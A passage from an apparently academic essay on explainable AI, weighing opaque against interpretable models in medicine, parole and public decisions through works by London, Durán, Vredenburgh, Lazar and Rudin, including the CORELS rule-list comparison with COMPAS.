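This mistake is hard to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model calls every unclear scan from the area serious, so surgeons operate on all of these patients. While the factory is open, 60 in every 100 need the operation. After it closes, only 15 do, so unnecessary operations rise from 40 to 85 in every 100. The hospital's survival figures will probably improve, because more of its patients were never in danger. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would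 have grown. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

London can accept that conclusion, since he asks for trials too. But a trial run while the factory was open would have supported the model, and a later audit of survival rates would have made it look even better. The hospital would need a new trial after the closure, so someone would first have to realise that the closure mattered. With a readable model, a doctor who knew about the factory could see how much weight the patient's address carried and ask whether that weight was still right.

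Another reply, from Blackman and colleagues, is that a doctor can compare a patient with the people whose records trained the model, just as a doctor can compare a patient with the participants in a drug trial. The developers must describe their data to make this possible, but nobody has to understand the network. The comparison would show if the training data included few patients of a certain age or ethnic group, but it would not reveal the factory problem, because the new patients have the same ages and addresses as the old ones.

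Developers can remove one difference between models and drugs by freezing a model, so that hospitals use exactly the version that researchers tested. The other difference is harder to remove, because a hospital today may be able to choose a model that it understands, while doctors a century ago had no such option with aspirin. The drug analogy is no reason to reject a model that the hospital understands if it works equally well.

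### Reliability as grounds for belief

London's case rests on the state of medical knowledge. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a more general defence, which they call computational reliabilism. It addresses how scientists can justifiably believe the results of computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check.

Their answer adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good cup from a bad machine is only luck. Durán and Formanek put the theory in this form:

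*If S believes p as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.*

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. S does not have to follow the steps inside m. But Durán and Formanek ask for something that Goldman does not: researchers who say that a method makes a simulation reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that method. They name four sources of reliability:

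- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one of which represented the people of Italy individually.
- **A history of successful and failed implementations.** Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
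- **Expert knowledge.** This covers the judgment of the people who build, use and assess the system.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation more secure than expert knowledge, which they regard as rather weak on its own, but they offer no way to measure how much each of the four sources adds to reliability.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine, using the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if the program is reliable, staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right even if no one can explain how the program calculated it. They doubt that a post-hoc explanation would add much, because the second algorithm that produces it is also opaque, so doctors would need a reason to trust that too. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to models that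 people can read directly, since these need no second algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. Véliz and colleagues noticed that the same article also calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for reliability. But *Response to our reviewers* (2021) presents Durán and Jongsma's theory as an alternative to transparency that does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

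A harder test of the theory is a network said to recognise criminals by their faces, which Durán (2025) discusses in *Beyond transparency*. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. It separated people who had convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as a sign that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data.

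Durán argues that these figures still don't justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any accepted knowledge about them. He therefore sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, including accuracy; the system's connection with scientific concepts, theories and expertise; and scrutiny by other people, through debate, testing and replication.

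This version handles the face network well, but it gives up the claim that a good test record is enough. It also requires a model to fit with what its field already knows, which comes close to the kind of justification Swartout wanted. London's examples show the danger of this requirement, because accepted theory once favoured radical mastectomy. London and Durán could agree about the face network, since Durán also doubts that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs, but they would find it harder to agree about a model that had passed every trial by using a pattern no theory could explain.

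### From an average to one patient

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true results most of the time. But a doctor has to decide about one patient, and a model's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy for patients like that one. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, but for only 30 of the 50 who have a rare condition. The model is 95% accurate overall but 60% accurate for patients with the condition, so a doctor who relies on the overall figure will trust it far too much for those patients.

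Reliabilists reply that the relevant accuracy figure is always the one for the kind of case in which the system will be used. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability as a tendency to give adequate results across those kinds of cases. Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only in some places. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, though some reports say IBM exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that the doctors could not assume the system would work as well in their countries as it had in the United States, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

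Testing each group separately helps until the groups become too small. Every patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, illness, medication and hospital, and an opaque model does not give a doctor the needed idea of which ones affect it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that an estimate of the system's uncertainty could serve as a further indicator, which might at least warn a doctor about an unusual patient. Drug trials have the same problem because they also report averages, so rejecting a network for it while continuing to prescribe the drugs would be unreasonable.

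Another solution is to check individual results by other means. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, study how astronomers turn sparse radio signals into pictures of black holes. Many different pictures fit the same signals, so agreement between separate methods matters a great deal. They conclude that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without knowing how it works internally, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, they see little need for interpretable models.

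Medicine has such checks for only some decisions. If a network flags a mole as cancerous, a laboratory can examine a sample before anyone starts treatment, but if it clears the mole, there may be no second test. If a model advises that a pneumonia patient can safely go home, the only check is what happens to the patient afterward.

A doctor's judgment is a weaker check on an opaque model than it seems. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors should at least be able to assess whether a system's outputs are reasonable. Doctors can recognize an absurd output. But the best reason to use an opaque model is that it detects things doctors miss, and in those cases a correct output may look unreasonable to the doctor who has to approve it.

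A justified belief also does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If 20 of every 100 flagged babies would develop sepsis, treating at once gives 80 babies a drug they do not need, and waiting delays treatment for 20. A more accurate system would flag fewer healthy babies, but doctors and parents would still have to weigh the side effects against the delay. Durán and Jongsma therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result.

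### Whether people are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that the House of Lords committee's demand for transparency applies a double standard, because human experts in safety-critical fields cannot show how they reach their decisions either.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the brain is largely a black box, and that people often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may form a view of a well-dressed applicant within seconds. Judges are susceptible too, even though their work requires them to give reasons. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. A judge may also decide on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for support. Even when a judge states how much weight each factor received in sentencing, the process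 that produced those weights stays hidden.

People accept everyday reasons for what others do because those reasons are useful. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give reasons at the same level. For example, an insurer's system might tell a driver that the cheapest rate was for people who did no more than 10% of their driving at night.

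The argument therefore gives unexplained models only limited support. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation and object only to demands to explain a model's inner workings, so a model that offers no reasons at all would fail their test. They also allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Blackman and colleagues report that AI already outperforms doctors at specific tasks. If it is also less biased at any of them, the complaint about a double standard no longer applies to those tasks, which are the cases where London's argument is strongest.

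Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines can be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Human minds developed slowly and in similar surroundings, so people are opaque in similar ways and make fairly predictable mistakes. AI systems learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill's examples range from new and better hidden forms of racism to an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions, but the argument does not depend on the extreme case. A tired radiologist may miss a shadow on an X-ray, but would not diagnose a patient from the word "portable" in the corner, as the network Rudin describes had learned to do.

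A defender of opaque models can answer that machines are easier to test than doctors. London argues that a doctor's accuracy is harder to measure and improve than a program's. Testers can run a network on thousands of cases and change one fact at a time, which would be impractical with a doctor. This only partly answers Hill's objection, because Hill is worried about failures that testers wouldn't think to look for.

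In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that everyday reasons are sometimes too shallow. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people, one could say that the plane's control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But investigators needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. They also argue that people bear more responsibility for how an algorithm works than for how a brain works, because they can redesign an algorithm much more easily. The crash is a good argument for documenting how engineers build a system, but a weaker one for readable models, because anyone with the plans could discover the reliance on one sensor without reading a network's weights.

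The remaining difference is that people can answer questions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that the answers may be rationalisations. But even a rationalisation can be useful to the person who hears it. If a doctor says that a patient needs surgery because of a test result, a colleague can point out that the laboratory mixed up the samples, and the doctor can reconsider. Testers can probe a network by changing its inputs, but it cannot take account of a fact for which it has no input. Müller points out that human decision-makers, too, face very high and formal demands for justification when the stakes are high, as in court.

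### Which answer the arguments support

In medicine, these arguments refute the strict answer if it requires a readable account of every calculation. That rule would forbid a network that had saved lives in a trial, even though doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. The arguments support the third answer, that validation can be enough, but London's conditions and the factory example show that validation must measure what happens to patients and be repeated when circumstances change.

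Rudin's rule against needless black boxes is also compatible with these arguments, because London's "lethal prejudice" is a preference for models that perform worse. When two models are equally accurate, choosing the readable one sacrifices no accuracy and gives doctors a better chance of noticing a closed factory or a strange effect of asthma. The two positions can therefore be combined into a standard that lets a hospital use an opaque model if it has passed proper trials and no readable model does as well. How much this standard would permit depends on how often opaque models are more accurate.

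London's argument is weaker outside medicine because it relies on tests that other institutions may be unable to run. A hospital can compare patients whose doctors used a model with patients whose doctors did not. But a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so it cannot easily measure how often the model's warnings were wrong.

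## Arguments that people are owed an explanation however accurate the model

Some philosophers argue that the state would owe a prisoner reasons for a parole decision even if its model almost never made a mistake. One version of this argument is that people need reasons to plan their lives and object to decisions. Another is that officials have a duty to show that they use their power properly. A separate argument for interpretable models in medicine is that patients' health is what matters, but the most accurate model is not always the best for it.

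### A right to plan and to object

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify its weakest teachers, and school officials used the scores when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its design was secret, and teachers could find nobody to explain the firings. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares their position to that of Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Her argument has four premises:

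1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected.
2. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and some private firms.
3. Opacity threatens it, because people can only guess what the rules require or what went wrong.
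4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do, at a cost that decision-makers can reasonably bear.

Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers in these institutions owe explanations to the people they decide about. They owe a statement of the rule and the main reasons for it, which is close to what Swartout called a justification, and an account of what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule, but not a trace of each output. The reasons help people object, and the practical account helps them plan. She adds that people should have free help from experts such as caseworkers, because few have time to study every institution that affects them.

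Vredenburgh supports the fourth premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the employers used a personality test, and all rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and might know their score without realising that the test was a poor guide to the job. Vredenburgh therefore thinks employers should have to say why they consider a test relevant.

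A general explanation can be enough to expose an individual error. Australia's "Robodebt" system billed people for welfare benefits that it calculated they should not have received. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 from January to June, then had no work and claimed benefits until December, the system would calculate an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the picker earned nothing, and would bill the picker. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own file.

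Robodebt is an easy case, though, because its method can be stated in one sentence. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking that its outputs match the network's on new cases. If they match in 90 of 100 cases, the other ten people will be given a rule that did not decide their case. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will allow only rough explanations, and she makes the duty to explain depend on what is at stake. Rough rules may be acceptable when an institution distributes benefits such as jobs, if they leave everyone equally well informed. But she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply when the institution distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to.

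Part of this argument would apply even to a perfect model. A prisoner who hopes for parole next year needs to know what the board looks for, even if this year's refusal was correct. People's interest in correcting mistakes would disappear only if the model made none, so it remains even when the error rate is low.

### Two prisoners and one accuracy figure

Suppose a parole board follows a model that is right 95% of the time, and refuses to release Daniel and Ruth. Each might conclude that there is a 5% chance that the refusal was a mistake. But the figure covers everyone the model assesses, including the people the board releases. The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on how many prisoners would reoffend. If the model is right about 95% of those who would and 95% of those who would not, the results for 1,000 prisoners are:

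| Prisoners who would reoffend | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

The chance of a mistaken refusal can therefore be 5% or almost one in three at the same accuracy. A real board could not complete the table, because it cannot check whether its refusals were mistaken.

Even the correct accuracy figure would be the same for Daniel and Ruth, so it could not help either of them show that their own refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that someone who disputes a decision by a model with 95% accuracy has to show that they probably belong to the other 5%. Daniel and Ruth need different information to do this.

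Daniel's file includes an assault committed by another prisoner with the same name. He needs to see the file, but nobody has to explain the model to him, because the board can correct the record and run the model again.

Ruth's file is accurate. It records that she missed six sessions of a rehabilitation course, and the model has learned that prisoners who miss sessions reoffend more often. But Ruth missed them because she was in hospital. She needs to know that the absences counted against her, and that the board regards absence as a sign that a prisoner is not trying to change. Otherwise she might never think to mention the hospital. A letter from her surgeon would not prove that she will obey the law, but it would show that the usual reason for refusing prisoners who miss sessions does not apply to her. The letter would therefore meet Huang and Grote's proposed standard, that the information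 should reveal a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review.

### Whether counterfactual explanations are enough

Ruth could learn about the absences from a sentence such as "had you attended every session, the board would have released you". This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A program usually finds one by searching for the smallest such change. For a model f and a person's data x, it looks for alternative data x′ that

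minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures how different the two sets of data are. The program needs only the model's outputs, so it works even if nobody understands the model.

The result depends on how the program measures difference. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least $20,000. An applicant with an income of $38,000 and a debt of $10,000 reaches $18,000. The applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt or $2,000 more income. If the program measures difference by adding up the dollars changed, it will report "had your debt been $1,000 lower, you would have qualified". This is true and may be useful, but it leaves out the bank's rule, the other way to qualify and any reason for counting debt twice.

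Huang and Grote distinguish two purposes an explanation can serve. Recourse means finding out how to get a better decision next time, and contestability means having grounds to demand that the institution revoke the decision it made. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to recourse, but a person may still be unable to act on them. An applicant cannot become three years younger, and a change in income may alter other facts in the file, such as savings. To contest a decision, people often need to know how it was affected by facts they cannot change, such as race, sex or age, so a single explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes.

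Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and an institution can choose the one that suits it. It might tell a rejected job applicant that one more year of experience would have been enough, but not that being white would have been enough too. Checking for discrimination can also take many queries. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex is changed in the data, but accept her if both are. Testing every combination of changes takes seven queries for three yes/no facts and 1,023 for ten.

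Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in a file, since Daniel could spot them by reading it. People may also need expert knowledge to recognise that a counterfactual exposes a mistake. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can dispute the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related.

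Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from a caseworker. Ruth could ask what would have happened if she had attended every session, and a good caseworker would ask her why she had missed some. The institution would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Caseworkers also cost money, and people with more resources may be better at using the answers to game the system.

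A counterfactual explanation therefore meets only part of the duty Vredenburgh describes. Because people also need the rule and the reasons for it, she distinguishes her proposal from statements about how a model's inputs affect its outputs. Ruth can use the statement about the missed sessions only if she also learns why the board thinks they matter.

### What officials owe the public

Strandburg (2019) points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate has focused mainly on explanations for the people a decision affects. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that those who exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole.

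Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, choices and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that AI concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could have done this without going through legislatures or courts.

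Lazar argues that those who hold such power must do more than use it well. They must follow public rules, treat similar cases alike, answer to others for what they do and have authority from the community. Citizens can't hold them to these conditions without knowing whether they meet them, so a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement, and concludes that the powerful must be able to explain how they decide.

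Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws but keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a stranger orders someone to pick up some litter. The stranger is one of the 1,000 but cannot prove it. He argues that the town has failed to give the stranger any authority, however well the computer chose. Similarly, he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. More accurate decisions would not answer this objection, because it is about who decides and how others can control them.

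The explanations Lazar wants are partly about the model and partly about the people behind it. They should show:

- which rules the system applies, and what data its developers trained it on
- whether it treats similar cases alike, which counterfactuals can help to test
- whether a slight change in the data would reverse a decision
- whether the features that drive its decisions are ones that ought to matter
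- who made each choice in its design and use, and who authorised them

These explanations do not include a trace of a network's arithmetic, and Lazar believes that institutions can already provide them. Institutions can give them to elected representatives in private if publishing them would help people game the system or help an enemy in war. He responds similarly to the claim that human decisions are just as opaque, arguing that an institution can show which procedure and evidence its staff used without examining their private motives.

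Officials could therefore meet most of this duty while using a neural network. The hardest requirement is to show that the network relies on appropriate features, since documents about its purpose and ownership cannot establish this. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, and says that relying on models that even experts cannot understand makes a community less self-governing. On this view, thorough records and tests make an opaque parole model more legitimate, but they do not fully make up for the lack of a rule that citizens can read.

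### An argument from patients' health

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend interpretability without claiming that patients have a right to it. They accept London's aim of improving patients' health, but argue that a model's effect on health also depends on the responses of doctors and patients, who may respond better to a model they can understand.

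For example, doctors sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues report that this is more common when doctors are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. In the earlier comparison, a network detects 930 of 1,000 cancers and a readable model detects 900. If doctors acted on 90% of the network's correct warnings and 97% of the readable model's, and missed the other cancers, they would treat 837 patients when using the network and 873 when using the readable model. The less accurate model would therefore help 36 more people. If doctors acted on both models' warnings equally often, the network would help more.

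Accuracy may also matter less when a tool has a limited task. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would examine themselves. The researchers argue that developers have reason to build what doctors will use, even if their preference for readable models is a prejudice. Preferring the most accurate black box could then be a "lethal prejudice" too.

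Hatherley and colleagues want an interpretable model, together with reasons that help a doctor judge whether its output is right, though they do not reject opaque models in general. Post-hoc explanations often fail to provide these reasons. A program may highlight the part of a breast scan that most affected a network's warning, but this does little to help a doctor who already disagrees with the warning decide whether to accept it. In this argument, developers and hospitals have a duty to choose whatever most improves patients' health.

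The reply by Hatherley and colleagues is strong against anyone who would choose a model by its test score. It is weaker against London's full position, because the trials he asks for would count the warnings that doctors ignored. The two sides disagree mainly about which model to choose before anyone has run such a trial. Hatherley and colleagues show that the more accurate model is not automatically the safer choice, but experiments are needed to measure any benefit from interpretability.

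### A model that saves more lives

None of these arguments rules out a hospital's use of an opaque diagnostic model that had saved lives in good trials. Hatherley and colleagues would welcome the result. Lazar allows an extremely valuable goal to outweigh the demand for legitimacy. He also gives three reasons why London's argument works better in medicine than elsewhere: researchers can verify treatments in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation protects people's ability to follow rules and challenge those who apply them, but diagnosing a tumour doesn't involve judging whether the patient broke a rule.

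Vredenburgh's argument would apply more directly to a model that decides who receives a donor organ. A patient who loses a place to someone else can reasonably ask what rule was used. Suppose an opaque model would save 105 patients a year and a readable rule would save 100. Vredenburgh holds that a right must be justifiable to each person it affects, and the five patients who would die under the readable rule have a powerful objection to it. So even her theory may permit the opaque model, though the hospital would still owe patients an account of its general aims and a way to correct errors in their files.

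### Whether a patient can agree to go without

Patients can validly consent to lithium without an explanation of how it works, if they know that its mechanism is uncertain and know the risks and alternatives. The same reasoning supports consent to an opaque diagnostic tool. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) attributes to the philosopher Berman Chan the stricter view that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. But respect for autonomy also supports letting an informed patient choose an opaque tool that has been better tested.

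Lazar discusses consent in connection with online platforms, and his conditions for it suggest two limits. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, which a patient may lack if the only hospital nearby uses the model. A prisoner who must accept the model or stay in jail has none. People also cannot consent on behalf of others, so one patient's agreement does not cancel what a public hospital owes to other citizens. Müller adds that people cannot give informed consent to the use of their personal data if neither they nor the experts can tell what a system does with it.

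### Reasons for a system and reasons for a decision

A parole board might explain why it adopted the model but decline to explain individual refusals. The philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice offers some support for this. As Buijsman describes it, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. Lazar also accepts that reasons for a whole system can sometimes satisfy the public, depending on the stakes and how feasible it is to explain individual decisions.

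These reasons would not be enough for Ruth, who could agree that the board was right to adopt the model and still be unable to show that the model was wrong about her. Buijsman likewise argues that publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases helps people challenge the system as a whole, but that someone disputing the reasoning behind a single decision has to know what that reasoning was.

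Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases, because explanations are unnecessary, impossible to obtain or worse than other ways of protecting people. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The parole example supports part of their view, since Daniel needs only access to his file. But Ruth cannot know in advance whether hers is one of the rare cases. Most appeals against conviction also fail, and people do not usually consider this a reason to abolish appeals.

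Buijsman would instead change what the model does. He describes a health insurer whose system pays the claims that score well and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI. Everyone whose claim fails can get an explanation from the person who rejected it. A parole board could likewise release low-risk prisoners on the model's advice and hold an ordinary hearing for everyone else, without showing its members the score. Ruth would then get reasons from people who could listen to her answer. The members might still guess that the model had rated her dangerous, and the public could still ask why the board had released the others.

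### Diagnosis and punishment

Doctors and patients both want a correct diagnosis, and a patient who doubts one can usually seek another opinion or refuse treatment, whereas a prisoner can do neither. The state punishes people against their will, and Vredenburgh notes that this is widely thought to be justified only if they had the chance to avoid punishment by obeying the rules. Buijsman cites the legal philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie for the view that defendants should have a chance to be heard even if the court would reach the right result without them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi similarly argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that public agencies respect people as agents partly by giving them adequate reasons.

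The state does not owe a long explanation for every penalty. *Reason-giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough. The driver knew the rule, can watch the evidence and could have stopped. A prediction of future crime may not meet these conditions, even when the model is completely readable. Rudin's short list of rules predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old could understand it in seconds, but if a board kept him in jail because of it, he could have done nothing to avoid the decision.

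## Comparisons of accuracy between interpretable and opaque models

Choosing between accuracy and explanation is hard only when an institution cannot have both. If a parole board had an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one, it could give Ruth the reasons for its decision without making more mistakes. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model many times, and the results differ between tabular data, such as court records or blood tests, and raw data, such as images and text.

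### Rudin's challenge to the trade-off

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with columns that already make sense to people, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She also criticises a graph from the American defence research agency DARPA that shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but is not based on data and has no units on its axes.

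She also thinks tests on a fixed dataset miss a benefit of readable models. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But because the team could interpret its results, it found problems in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

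Others noticed the strength of simple models before Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 paper, credits the statistician David Hand with showing, more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining predictive power could still matter a great deal in a high-risk setting.

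### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, which takes more than 130 inputs. She compares it with the short list of rules described at the start, which comes from CORELS, an algorithm she developed with Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. In full, the list that CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida, is:

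```
If age is 18-20 and sex is male                   -> predict arrest within two years
Else if age is 21-23 and earlier offences are 2-3 -> predict arrest within two years
Else if earlier offences are more than 3          -> predict arrest within two years
Else                                              -> predict no arrest
```

The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

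Here λ is the penalty added to the error rate for each rule. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule lowers the total only if it corrects more than 5 predictions in every 1,000. Suppose a three-rule list gets 33.5% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. A ten-rule list has a penalty of 0.05, so it has to get fewer than 30% of cases wrong to have a lower total.

CORELS avoids checking every possible list, which would take far too long. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates a limit on how good any extension of an unfinished list could be. If that limit is worse than the best list found so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that no better one exists. On the Florida data this took less than a minute. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions CORELS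 considered, so another kind of model might still do better.

Angelino and colleagues tested the CORELS rule lists on people outside the training data. Over ten splits of the records, CORELS predicted correctly for 66.5% of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference too small to show that either is better. The two also made similar patterns of errors across racial groups, so the readable rules were not fairer.

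COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. The rule lists matched its accuracy, which shows that secrecy and 130 inputs brought no measurable gain. The rule lists also matched random forests on the same data, which is better evidence about complexity. But every model in the comparison was wrong about roughly a third of people. The records may contain little more that would help to predict arrest, in which case a complex model could not be much more accurate.

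Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on their rule lists, which do not describe the causes of crime or weigh the harm of jailing someone needlessly against that of releasing someone dangerous. Their result is a reason to doubt that courts need COMPAS, but it does not justify using the three rules to decide whom to jail.

A long form also gives staff more chances to make a mistake. If they enter 1% of items wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). For a rule list that needs only age, sex and earlier offences, the figure would be about 3%. Many of these errors would not change the score, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions. A complicated model may therefore be less accurate in use than it was in tests.

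### Why a simple model may do as well

Rudin's explanation for such ties is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given dataset, it is the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Limited data often cannot distinguish between models whose accuracy differs by a small margin, such as one percentage point. For example, an accuracy of 66% measured on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so two models that differ by one point may be equally good. Rudin argues that if the set of models within a small margin of the best one is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can understand. She suspects that such large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

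A simplified calculation shows that a larger set is more likely to contain a readable model. Suppose each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being readable, independently of the others. A set of 100 models then has a 9.5% chance of containing a readable one, and a set of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. But if no readable model can do the task well, the chance is zero however large the set is. For example, thousands of different networks might recognise a tumour equally well without any of them being readable.

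The argument is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs support. Even where such a model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard.

### Results on tables

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Schools and assessors could handle only a quarter of cases, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of flagged cases that were correct, among the quarter with the highest model scores.

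| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

If assessors inspect 1,000 houses chosen by the best opaque model, 850 will belong on the list, compared with 780 for the best readable model. This difference barely shows in overall accuracy. Only one opaque model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, produced the gain. The other two opaque models scored 0.77 and 0.78, no better than a single readable tree. Bell and colleagues did not test a neural network.

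*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the September 2026 comparison mentioned at the start, reports an AUC of 0.917 for opaque models, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. The opaque figure is an average over four types of model, only one of which is a neural network, and over datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, spam and wine. The best opaque model for each dataset may have done better than this average, so the real gap between opaque and additive models could be larger than 0.017.

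The paper attributes the gap between the opaque and additive models to interactions between facts, such as the one in the toy network, where B's effect depended on A. An additive model must give B the same effect whether or not A is present.

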